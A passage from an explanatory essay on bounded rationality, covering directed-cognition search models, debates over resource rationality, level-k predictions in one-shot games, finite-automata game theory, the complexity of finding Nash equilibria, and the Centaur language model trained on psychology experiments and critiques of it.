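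Directed cognition also ignores that one thought may lead to another, so it undervalues thinking. Suppose two options look equally good, and thinking reveals the difference between them at a steady rate. The best policy is to stop when one option leads by 0.25 × σ²/q, where σ² measures how much each second of thought reveals and q is the cost of a second. Someone using directed cognition stops at a lead of about 0.10 × σ²/q. By Gabaix and Laibson's formula, this person gets about 65% of the best policy's gain from thinking.

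The experimenters tested the directed cognition model with twelve large diagrams. In each, ten starting boxes led by chance through several columns of gains and losses. Students picked a starting box in each diagram, and the experimenters paid them the average value of their chosen box in one of the twelve. A diagram could contain about 100,000 paths. In one diagram, directed cognition examined seven paths and picked a box worth $4.12, although another was worth $6.88. More students chose the $4.12 box than any other.

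Across all twelve diagrams, directed cognition matched the choices of 230 students better than a model that calculates every value perfectly and without effort. But a simpler rule, which follows every branch with a probability of at least 30%, matched them as well as directed cognition did. Gabaix and Laibson couldn't test a model of someone who thinks optimally when thinking takes effort, because nobody could compute what that person would do.

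*Costly Information Acquisition* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2006) therefore uses a game that is simple enough to solve. A player can take $1 for certain or inspect either of two risky projects, at $1 each, to find out whether it is a winner. The player may inspect both but can take only one project.

| Project | Prize if it wins | Chance of winning | Score under optimal search | Score under directed cognition |
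| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long shot | $21 | 9% | 21 − 1/0.09 = 9.89 | 0.09 × (21 − 1) − 1 = 0.80 |
| Good bet | $10 | 76% | 10 − 1/0.76 = 8.68 | 0.76 × (10 − 1) − 1 = 5.84 |

In optimal search, the player should first inspect the project with the higher score. A project's score is the sure amount that would make a player indifferent about whether to inspect it. The long shot scores higher because a player who finds that it has failed can still try the good bet. If the player starts with the good bet and it wins, inspecting the long shot would add only 0.09 × (21 − 10) = $0.99 on average, which is less than the fee. Directed cognition does not account for this because it evaluates only the next inspection.

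In five games of this kind, 129 students chose the first move predicted by directed cognition 63% of the time and the optimal one 34% of the time. The result counts against optimal search, but it is weaker evidence for directed cognition. Someone who began with the project that pays more on average would make the first move that directed cognition predicts in all ten games the students played, including five in which the two theories agree. Students also had little reason to work out which order was better, because in the game above the optimal order earns $7.11 on average and the other order $7.03.

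A further experiment gave 388 students a choice among eight goods with ten features each, most of them hidden in boxes until the student clicked. To search optimally, a student would have to keep track of 17 changing quantities, too many even for a supercomputer. When the students had a time limit, the directed cognition model chose the same good as they did 54% of the time, compared with 13% for a random choice. The model was less accurate about how many boxes they opened. When students could divide their time among the games as they liked, they opened 26 boxes per game, while the model predicted fewer than 16 if their time was worth what they expected to earn.

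A model very like directed cognition did badly in Callaway's experiments, both at earning points and at predicting people's clicks. It also treated each click as the last, but it evaluated only one click at a time, whereas Gabaix and colleagues' model could evaluate opening several boxes in a row. This difference can matter. Suppose A looks worth 1.5, B is worth 0, and each of two hidden facts is equally likely to raise or lower A's value by 1. Neither fact alone can make B the better choice, so a person who considers them one at a time sees no reason to look. Together, they lower A to −0.5 a quarter of the time, and switching to B then gains 0.5, so looking at both is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

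### Who chooses the way to think?

Savage suspected that including the effort of calculation in the theory would lead to a paradox. The economists John Conlisk and Barton Lipman both examined the problem behind this suspicion, which is that if thinking takes effort, so does working out how much to think. The person who calculated that inspecting B was worth 2.5 had to do some arithmetic. Deciding whether that arithmetic was worthwhile takes more thought, and so does deciding whether that extra thought was worthwhile, and so on without end.

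Deciding how to think can be harder than solving the original problem, as with the knapsack. In the spider's web, a person chooses among only eight routes, but to click optimally they need a rule that covers more than four billion possible patterns of revealed amounts. A person able to find that rule could easily have compared the eight routes. This objection applies equally to Stigler's buyers and to rational inattention, so it gives no reason to prefer a classical model with added costs.

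Conlisk advised stopping the regress at some level by assumption. Gabaix and colleagues follow this advice by assuming that the calculations within directed cognition take no effort. They admit that this is unrealistic and that they do it for convenience. But their procedure requires far less calculation than the optimal one, so the assumption ignores less effort than it would for the optimal procedure.

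Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, childhood development and learning work on the problem, though these processes are limited too. People can adapt only to what they and their ancestors have experienced. Lieder and Griffiths therefore don't expect anyone's procedures to be perfectly resource-rational.

Evolution can't have prepared anyone for a web of hidden points, so the people in Callaway's experiments must either have learned a good procedure within minutes or adapted one they already had. The researchers say nobody understands well how people could learn so quickly when there are so many possible situations. Gabaix and colleagues start from the same premise but expect people to use crude methods in an artificial task, though the brain may have evolved special methods for problems our ancestors faced.

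Rich and colleagues proved that evolution's search for the best heuristics is itself intractable, which weakens the reply further. The evidence that people use nearly the best procedure in the spider's web is that the predictions were mostly right. This evidence would be more convincing if the researchers could also show how people came to use that procedure.

### Is everything optimal under some constraint?

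If people plan badly, a modeller can always propose a limit that makes their plan the best available. The optimal model failed to predict that people would click forwards, but it fits their behaviour once it includes an extra penalty for thinking backwards. *The Bayesian boom* reports that the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis raised an earlier form of this objection in 2012. They complained that models of ideal reasoning had so many adjustable assumptions that they could present almost any behaviour as optimal, and they called the results "just so" stories.

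In a published comment on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Wei Ji Ma, one of the four-in-a-row researchers, and Michael Woodford, who helped to develop the noise model of cautious gambling, noted that nobody has a principled way to decide which limits to assume. In another comment, Dobromir Rahnev pointed out that the method could never show that people are resource-rational, even if they were. When a model of this kind succeeds, it shows that the assumption is useful, but not that it is true.

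Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus were more hostile. They argued that a serious version of the theory has to claim that people strike the best balance between effort and the quality of their decisions, and that common sense is enough to see that they don't. Some of their examples were memory failures that a shortage of brain cells can't explain. They also thought the theory predicts very little about the detail of human decisions.

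The two complaints fit different versions of the theory. If the modeller fixes the limits in advance, the theory makes definite predictions that can be false. Lieder and Griffiths themselves give the example of people judging which way most dots on a screen are moving. Researchers can calculate how much evidence people should collect before answering to earn the most per minute, and people collect more than that. If the modeller can choose the limits afterwards, a finding like this only leads to another model, perhaps one in which people dislike making mistakes.

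Lieder and Griffiths reply that optimality is part of their method, not a finding. They argue that many mental procedures could produce the same behaviour, and that asking which would be best is an efficient way to decide which to test first. They describe resource rationality as "a methodological device" for turning assumptions about people's limits into exact models. They answer Davis and Marcus that a procedure that is best on average will still go wrong in particular cases, and that human memory may be better suited to our ancestors' needs than to remembering ten-digit numbers.

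This is a reasonable defence of the method. Callaway's group derived different search orders for different webs before running the experiments, and the predictions were largely correct. They could not have worked out from a list of heuristics which one to expect in which web. But if optimality is only a tool for finding hypotheses, the models' success can't also be evidence that human errors are rational. A classical economist could defend utility maximisation in the same way, and Friedman more or less did. The two sides would then have to compare how well their tools work. The answers about memory and average performance also make the theory harder to refute, since almost any error could be an exception or a leftover from an earlier environment.

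### Why start with fewer limits?

*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends the order in which these modellers work. They start by modelling a person with few limits and add more when real people do worse than the model. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this is better than starting with many limits and removing them, because a model with fewer limits is easier to refute.

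The clicking experiments illustrate the argument. Suppose one hypothesis is that people's only limit is the cost of a click, and another is that they also have trouble thinking backwards. If the second is true, people will sooner or later search forwards when they should not, which refutes the first. But if the first is true, no observation will refute the second, because the trouble might still appear in a larger web. The claim that all ravens are black is similar, since one white raven would refute it but no number of black ravens could prove it.

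A researcher who starts by assuming the fewest limits, and adds one only when the data require it, will eventually reach the right set and never abandon it. A researcher who assumes an extra limit too early, and keeps it whatever happens, will never discover that it is false. Dropping the assumption after a long run of behaviour that shows no sign of the limit is also risky. The limit might be real but not yet visible in the data, so the researcher could abandon a correct theory and have to return to it later.

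The guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't specify how many experiments it will take. It also requires hypotheses that can be put in order, each adding a limit to the one before. The hypothesis that a person has a poor memory and the hypothesis that they have little energy for thinking can't be ordered this way. Practice also changes people, so nobody can observe how the same person would have learned a task differently. The argument therefore works better for what people have in common than for any individual.

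Fleig-Goldstein also concedes the main point of the previous objection. He defines a limit as anything in a person's psychology that makes them do worse at a task, so everyone is resource-rational by definition and no evidence could show otherwise. He sees this as an advantage, because a failed prediction must then come from a mistake about people's limits. But his limits include using too few mental samples when one has the resources for more. Most people would call that a waste of resources, which the theory was supposed to rule out. On this version, calling people resource-rational explains nothing until the modeller specifies their limits. The argument would also justify an economist in first assuming that people have no limits, provided the economist drops that assumption when the data refute it.

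## Playing a game once: how people predict an opponent

A person filling a knapsack or guiding a spider through a web deals only with fixed facts. When a payoff also depends on somebody else's choice, the person has to predict what the other will do, while the other is trying to predict them. Economists call this situation a game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) study such choices in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* and use the game below as an example. Suppose Ann chooses a row and Ben chooses a column, at the same time and without talking, and they play only once.

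| | Ben chooses C | Ben chooses D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann chooses A | Ann 17, Ben 20 | Ann 30, Ben 7 |
| Ann chooses B | Ann 34, Ben 2 | Ann 15, Ben 2 |

### Three ways to predict Ann's choice

The classical prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. The players may also choose at random, with set probabilities. If there is any chance that Ann will choose A, Ben does better with C. But if Ben chooses C, Ann does better with B, where she gets 34 instead of 17. Ann therefore chooses B for certain in every equilibrium. Ben then gets 2 whatever he does, so he may choose at random, as long as he picks C at least 47% of the time, because Ann would otherwise prefer A.

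Equilibrium requires Ann to calculate correctly and to have correct beliefs about what Ben will do. Level-k models drop the second requirement. They start from an imaginary level-0 player, who chooses at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. At level 1, Ann assumes that Ben is equally likely to choose C or D, so she values A at (17 + 30)/2 = 23.5 and B at (34 + 15)/2 = 24.5. At level 2, she assumes that Ben thinks she is equally likely to choose A or B. He would then value C at 11 and D at 4.5, so she expects him to choose C and values B at 34 and A at 17.

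Ann chooses B at both levels, as she does in equilibrium, but B is better by one point at level 1 and by 17 points at level 2. This difference matters if people choose by a noisy best response, which economists call a quantal response. They then make mistakes, but fewer when the better option has a larger advantage. Peterson and colleagues used the same formula for gambles, and η again measures how consistently people choose. If η is 0.2, a level-1 Ann chooses B only 55% of the time. A level-2 Ann who thinks Ben is as error-prone as she is expects him to choose C 79% of the time, and she chooses B 88% of the time.

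Caution can make a level-1 player choose row A instead of row B, because B's two payoffs are further apart. Under the utility function that Zhu and colleagues use, a player who values an even chance of 17 or 30 points (row A) at 22.5, one less than its average, values an even chance of 34 or 15 (row B) at 22.3. She would lean slightly towards A, which nobody chooses in equilibrium.

### 2,416 games

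To compare these models, Zhu and colleagues generated 1,208 two-by-two games and had people play both sides of each, which made 2,416 problems. More than 4,600 people each played 20 of these problems, making 93,460 decisions. They faced a new opponent every time and learned no results until the end, when one game paid a bonus of up to 50 cents. The researchers scored each model by its completeness, with random play as the baseline and an unconstrained neural network as the best achievable performance.

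| Model | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| The same, with a network setting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with a network also setting the mixture | 97% |

The network is a reasonable benchmark because no model could do much better. In the 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that its average squared error on new games was 0.0073. With about 39 people per problem, chance differences in who played would alone produce an error of roughly 0.004.

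Equilibrium predicted people's choices less accurately than its score suggests. Its squared error in the preprint was 0.1625, against 0.0875 for predicting an even split every time, because it usually makes all-or-nothing predictions. If 55% of people choose B in Ann's game, equilibrium predicts that everyone will and is wrong by 45 percentage points, while the even split is wrong by only five. Equilibrium's score is positive only because the researchers used R², which here can be positive when predictions rise and fall with people's choices, even if they are far too extreme.

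People were playing these games for the first time, without practice or feedback. The low score is evidence against equilibrium as an account of how people approach a new game. It doesn't show what they would do after playing the same game fifty times, and economists often defend equilibrium as the result of experience.

The 82% is more surprising because a level-1 player ignores the opponent's payoffs. Most of what anyone can predict about these choices therefore requires no assumption that people think about their opponent's incentives. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same with three-by-three games, where noisy level-1 play was 72.7% complete and adding higher levels of reasoning raised this only to 72.9%. They suspect that the higher levels would help more in predicting people who had learned from feedback.

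### Noise that depends on the game

The last two models in the table keep the economic formulas but use a network to set η for each game from its eight payoffs. In the preprint, varying only the player's own noise raised the completeness of the level-2 model from 86% to 94%. Varying only beliefs about the opponent's noise made it less accurate. The games therefore seem to differ more in how hard it is to find a good reply than in how hard it is to guess the opponent's move.

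Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of games associated with noisy choices. People chose more consistently when one equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. They chose less consistently when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when the comparison between the rows depended heavily on the column. In Ann's game, B is 17 points better than A in one column and 15 points worse in the other, so the averages differ by only one point. The researchers measure this conflict as 17/2 + 15/2 − 1 = 15. If B were one point better than A in both columns, the averages would still differ by one point, but the conflict would be zero and Ann could choose B without predicting Ben's choice.

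They combined such features into a complexity index that anyone can calculate from the payoffs. In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index, with a correlation of 0.21. The researchers registered a second experiment in advance, with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people. In it, the index had a correlation of 0.23 with response time and 0.24 with people's doubts about whether they had made the best choice. All three correlations are in the predicted direction, but each accounts for only 4% to 6% of the variation between games.

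The index also captures only part of what the network does. In the preprint, it explained a third of the variation in the noise that the network assigned to different games. The 97% figure comes from a model that includes the network, so much of what that model has learned has not yet been described in words.

Some of the noise may have little to do with difficulty. The feature with the largest weight in the preprint's index was how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeded the opponent's. Zhu and colleagues included it because people may care about fairness. If a player gave up points to help a less fortunate opponent, a model that assumes people want only points for themselves would count the choice as a mistake. The index also rises with the player's highest payoff. Because η multiplies differences in points, the network would have to lower η in high-paying games if people respond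 to ratios, as the students in Khaw, Li and Woodford's gambling experiment did.

### Was the behaviour explained or only fitted?

The economic formulas restrict what the network can predict. If it could change only η, it could predict that anywhere between 50% and 100% of people would choose the row the formula favours, so a game in which most people chose the other row would count against the model. If the network can also change beliefs about the opponent, it can sometimes change which row the formula favours, but not when one row is better in both columns.

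The researchers tested the models on games they had not used for fitting, so the good fit suggests that the network had learned patterns that extend to new games. Because the model kept the formulas, they could also see that the main pattern was in how sharply people respond to a difference in value. An unconstrained network might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to tell. But the good fit doesn't show that people form a belief, calculate two values and then make an error, because someone who compared the rows at a glance and was easily confused by conflicting payoffs could make similar choices.

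Noisy level-1 play, a simpler model with a single adjustable number, has better support as an explanation, even though it predicts less accurately. Fudenberg and colleagues measured its restrictiveness at 0.93, far above prospect theory's score on two-outcome lotteries. This means it could not have fitted most conceivable patterns of play, yet it fits the actual pattern fairly well. Allowing more levels of reasoning lowered restrictiveness to 0.82 with almost no gain in accuracy. Calculating restrictiveness for the models that contain networks would show how much of their extra accuracy comes from flexibility.

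### Searching for games that break a theory

How well a theory predicts also depends on who picks the games. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2017) first tried to predict which row most people would choose in 86 three-by-three games from earlier laboratory studies. Level-1 was right in 72% of the games, and a learning algorithm using features of the games was right in 77%, so they examined the games that only the algorithm predicted correctly.

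In one game, the level-1 row paid 43, 91 or 11, depending on the opponent's choice, averaging 48.3. Only 30% of people chose it, while 51% chose a row that paid 47, 51 or 28, averaging 42. In the other games, people also preferred a row with a slightly lower average and less variable payoffs. Adding one parameter for risk aversion raised the accuracy of level-1 to 79%, higher than the algorithm's. The researchers had used the algorithm to find these games, but they had to identify the pattern themselves. Liang reports that the extended model also did well in a later analysis by other researchers.

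Fudenberg and Liang next tried 200 games with random payoffs, and level-1 predicted play in them well. They therefore trained an algorithm to predict how often people would choose the row that the risk-averse version of level-1 predicted. They generated new games, keeping only those where this predicted share was at most half, until they had 200. They then had 40 people play each one.

| Games | Level-1 right | Random choice among equilibrium rows right |
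| --- | --- | --- |
| 86 games from earlier experiments | 72% | 42% |
| 200 games with random payoffs | 87% | 57% |
| 200 games selected to defeat level-1 | 36% | 43% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so level-1 was almost no help in predicting play in the last set. The change was not mainly due to a difference in participants. When similar online workers played the original laboratory games, level-1 was right 68% of the time, close to the original 72%.

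People's choices in the last set were still predictable. In one game, the top row paid 90, 30 or 45, and the middle row paid 80, 55 or 37. The middle row had the higher average (57.3 against 55), but 72% of people chose the top one. If both players chose their first option, each would get 90, the highest payoff in the game, and neither could gain by switching. A rule that predicts the equilibrium that pays both players the most was right in 65% of these games. A combined model, which uses a few yes-or-no tests of each game to select which theory to apply, was right in 79% of all the games, compared with 68% for risk-averse level-1 and 56% for the equilibrium rule.

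This partly supports the classical theory. People often choose an equilibrium when it is obviously good for both players, which is also when Zhu and colleagues found less noise. But they might choose it without reasoning about equilibria. A pair of choices that gives both players their highest payoff is always an equilibrium, so someone who only looks for the largest total payoff would choose it too. Games in which the largest total payoff is not an equilibrium would distinguish these two ways of choosing.

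### Players as small machines

Economic theorists have also built computational models of players. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The machines play the prisoner's dilemma infinitely many times. In each round, both get 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

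A machine can represent a strategy compactly. A complete plan for only 100 rounds must specify a move after each of more than 10⁵⁹ possible histories. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs a machine with only two states.

In the standard theory, two tit-for-tat players can cooperate forever. Rubinstein also assumes that players prefer a machine with fewer states if it earns the same average payoff. When both players use tit-for-tat, neither enters the state that punishes a defection, so each can drop it and earn as much with a simpler machine. But if one player's machine always cooperates, the other player earns more by defecting. Rubinstein proves that permanent cooperation can't be a solution under this assumption, however little weight players give to simplicity. The players may instead defect throughout or take turns exploiting each other,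 which gives them an average of 1 each if they alternate. He compares the lost threat to abilities and institutions that decay when people don't use them.

Limiting the number of states a machine has can make cooperation possible. If both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, the standard theory predicts no cooperation. By backward induction, they should defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, and therefore in every round before it. A machine with too few states to count the rounds can't follow this reasoning. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that limiting states can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the machines have enough states to count the rounds, provided that the limit on at least one of them grows slowly enough with the length of the game.

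Neither result is evidence about how people play. Each player still chooses the best machine against the other's, and Rubinstein says he leaves out the effort of working out which machine that is. He also admits that treating a person as such a machine is partly artificial. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) also measures complexity by the number of states, which is only one of many possible measures.

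The theorems show that assuming limited memory predicts very little unless the form of the limit is specified. Slightly reducing players' payoffs for using more memory removes permanent cooperation from a game in which the standard theory allows it, while capping memory allows cooperation in a game where the standard theory rules it out. Rubinstein's version also suggests an experiment in which, after two people have cooperated for a long time, the experimenter secretly replaces one cooperative move with a defection. If people drop threats they never use, the other player should be slow to retaliate.

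### Equilibria that are hard to find

Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, if players can choose at random. His proof doesn't provide a quick way to find one. Because an equilibrium always exists, the usual way of showing that a problem is NP-hard doesn't suit the problem of finding it. Computer scientists instead use a class called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes this class as problems that must have solutions because of a particular combinatorial principle. Finding such a solution is like following a long path without branches or loops. Someone who starts at one end knows that there must be another, but may have to take an enormous number of steps to reach it.

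*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the complexity class PPAD, even with two players. Earlier proofs had covered games with more players. Experts generally believe that no efficient method works for every two-player game, though nobody has proved it. Finding a very close approximation is just as hard in this sense. A faster method exists for a fixed margin of error, but the lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describe a later proof that, under stronger assumptions, even this problem has no efficient method if the margin is small enough.

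None of this explains why the equilibrium predictions were so poor in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The theorems are about how the time needed to find an equilibrium grows as players get more options. Each player here had only two, so Ann can find the equilibrium by comparing a few pairs of numbers.

They are more relevant to the as-if defence of equilibrium, that players reach it by trial and error even if nobody calculates it. The argument that van Rooij and colleagues made about optimal choice applies here too. If no efficient method for finding an equilibrium exists, no process that a computer can efficiently imitate will always reach one quickly, whether it is learning, evolution or competition between firms. *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics* answered a similar argument about shoppers by showing that economists could choose a utility function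 that is easy to maximise. That reply is less useful when the payoffs are already known, as they are in these experiments.

Some economists doubt that such theorems matter for their subject. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) replies that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets, so is the difficulty of finding them. This is fair, but the theorems show only that equilibria are hard to find in the worst cases. Efficient methods exist for games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and for games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out bad options. An economist can still assume equilibrium in a large market or auction, but should give a reason to think that the game is one of the easy ones, or that the players have had enough time to learn.

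## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

Prospect theory covers gambles and level-k models cover games, but neither can predict how people remember a list of digits or learn from experience. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, to predict choices in any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. They hope it will lead to a unified theory of the mind, but several critics think it isn't a theory at all.

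### Experiments turned into text

Binz and colleagues collected 160 psychological experiments and turned each participant's session into a text containing the instructions and what the person saw, chose and received in each round. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, mostly in learning and decision-making tasks.

A language model predicts how a text continues. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the technology company Meta, has about 70 billion weights and had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. Binz and colleagues trained it further on Psych-101, which AI researchers call fine-tuning. They left the original weights alone and added a small correction to each layer of the network. Where Llama multiplies a layer's input X by a table of weights W, Centaur computes

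Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂

Training adjusts only L₁ and L₂, and α scales the correction they produce. Both tables are small because L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, which L₂ then expands to the size of the output. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million entries, while L₁ and L₂ together have 128,000. The corrections add 0.15% to the number of weights in the model, which is about 100 million adjustable numbers, or roughly ten for every choice in the data.

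Centaur's training counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, not errors in predicting the instructions. It took one pass through the data, which lasted about five days on a single processor.

### Centaur against the specialists

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks. Centaur therefore gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on a typical trial, and the specialised models about 57%.

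An earlier version of the study, Binz, Akata and colleagues' 2024 preprint *Centaur*, gives the scores for each kind of task.

| Task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peterson and colleagues' online gambles | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 (prospect theory) |
| Gambles from the 2018 prediction competition | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.66 (prospect theory) |
| A smaller sum soon or a larger one later | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.66 (a standard formula for discounting the future) |
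| Two slot machines, with one or six free choices | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 (a learning model) |

Centaur did better than the specialised model in 30 of the 32 kinds of task for which the researchers had one. It did worse on the slot machines and on a test of judging grammar.

Prospect theory did surprisingly poorly on the online gambles, barely beating a coin toss, although the learned version predicted the majority's choice in 82% of such problems. Single choices are harder to predict than majorities, but the comparison also put the theory at a disadvantage. The researchers used the same parameters for everyone in an experiment, so a cautious person and a bold one got identical predictions. They also replaced the usual curve for weighting probabilities with a straight line. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) notes that modellers usually fit such models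 to each person separately and test them on that person's other choices. Centaur can also adapt to the person, because it reads all of their earlier choices before making each prediction.

### What the earlier choices are worth

This information can matter more than any understanding of gambles. Suppose people choose between gambles A and B five times, as Peterson and colleagues' participants did for each problem. Half prefer A, half prefer B, and each person repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that uses only the payoffs and probabilities can't score better than 0.69. One that ignores the gambles and just predicts that people will usually repeat their previous choice scores 0.69 on the first choice and 0.33 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.40.

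In the preprint, Binz and colleagues tested how much Centaur gains in this way. They estimated how predictable people's choices would be from the problem alone, for the online gambles and for the choices between money now and money later. Centaur predicted both better than this supposed limit because it could use patterns in each person's sequence of choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models, and both achieved roughly half of what the estimate suggested was possible. Centaur's large advantage over prospect theory in these gambles therefore comes from using the person's preceding choices, not from a better account of how people value gambles.

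Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion. They found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even when the text contained only choices and no task, but that it did worse than those models in some other tasks when the history of choices was removed. Using the history is reasonable, because people do have habits, but an account of bounded rationality has to explain how somebody makes the first choice as well as why they repeat it.

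### New stories and new tasks

Predicting behaviour in experiments it was not trained on is a more demanding test of Centaur. One of these experiments was a new version of the two-step task, in which a person chooses between two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the person chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose the chosen rocket goes to the other rocket's planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who thinks ahead will switch rockets next time, because the other rocket is more likely to reach that planet, while someone who just repeats choices that led to treasure will keep the same one.

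Centaur was trained on a version of the task with rockets. On a version that other researchers had run with flying carpets, it scored 0.51 (lower is better), against 0.61 for a specialised model and 0.63 for Llama. In a second test, people chose among three options, whereas the most similar training experiment had two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98, which was not much better than the 1.10 for picking at random. In a third test, on logical reasoning, the extra training improved Llama's score from 1.92 to 1.65. The researchers had deliberately kept logic problems out of Psych-101, and they had no specialised model to compare with Centaur on this test.

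The specialised models had to keep the parameters that fitted the most similar old experiment, whereas Centaur was again given each new person's earlier choices. Still, the extra training improved its predictions every time, so Centaur had learned something about human choices that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Minitaur, a smaller version based on a model with 8 billion weights, did nearly as well on familiar experiments but less reliably on new ones.

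Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur helps predict people's response times. People usually respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose, so the researchers compared response times with the entropy of Centaur's predictions. Centaur accounted for more of the variation in response times than Llama or the specialised models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that this is mostly another measure of how well Centaur predicts choices. The entropy is calculated entirely from the predicted probabilities, so any model that gets those probabilities right will also predict where people hesitate. The result is useful for predicting delays, but it isn't evidence that Centaur goes through the same steps as a person.

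### From a black box to a short rule

Binz and colleagues' best argument that Centaur can help theorists is a worked example. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated positive or negative. Psychologists had considered three rules for this choice. A person could count the positive ratings, weight them by each expert's reliability before adding them up, or follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently, a rule called take-the-best.

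The researchers gave transcripts of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, and asked it what strategy each person was using. One of its answers combined two of the original rules by counting each product's positive ratings and, if the products tied, going by the best expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted people's choices better than the three original rules. The formula scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices contained a pattern that the new rule missed.

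They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average:

score = s × (take-the-best score) + (1 − s) × (number of positive ratings)

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2. The take-the-best score weights the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.75. If s is 0.9, a person's totals are 1 for A and 0.875 for B, so they choose A. If s is 0.5, B's total rises to 1.375 and they choose B. This short, easily read formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

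The formula doesn't support Binz and colleagues' conclusion that people combine heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings, because an average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If s is 0.5, for example, the formula is the same as adding up the ratings with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The old weighted rule had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while the new one has weights that can vary from person to person. An economist could call the result a utility function with adjustable tastes. The method produced a better formula, but the choices can't show whether people mix two heuristics or add up weighted ratings.

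Centaur was useful here because it showed which choices were predictable in an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, normally far too few to train a network. However, Centaur had already been trained on data from other participants in the same experiment.

### Predicting a choice or behaving like a person

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave nothing like a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose somebody picks the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if that model plays alone, starting on the left-hand machine, it never switches, even after the machine stops paying.

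Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task with two machines. One paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds were swapped. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. When the models played the task themselves, Llama adapted more clearly, while Centaur was slower to change machines and in some runs never did. The choices they predicted came from a simple simulated learner rather than from people, although people do normally switch a few rounds after the odds change.

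The task with one or six free choices used real human data. People with six choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they discover. Centaur showed no such effect when it played alone. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar amount, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. These findings can both be true because the two groups used different measures. Binz and colleagues looked at average earnings and at how strongly players favoured the less familiar machine, while Namazova's group looked at how often players picked the better machine as the game went on.

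The third task was a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101. People have to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people did, and a specialised model predicted and imitated people better. These were only three tasks, but this sort of test matters for one of Centaur's proposed uses, trying out new experiments on a computer before recruiting participants.

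### Instructions and human limits

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur's responses depend on what a task requires. They took the four tasks in which it did best and changed the text in three ways.

| Change to the text | Tasks in which Centaur still beat the specialised model |
| --- | --- |
| No instructions, but a full record of each round | 4 of 4 |
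| A false instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Nothing except the person's choices | 2 of 4 |

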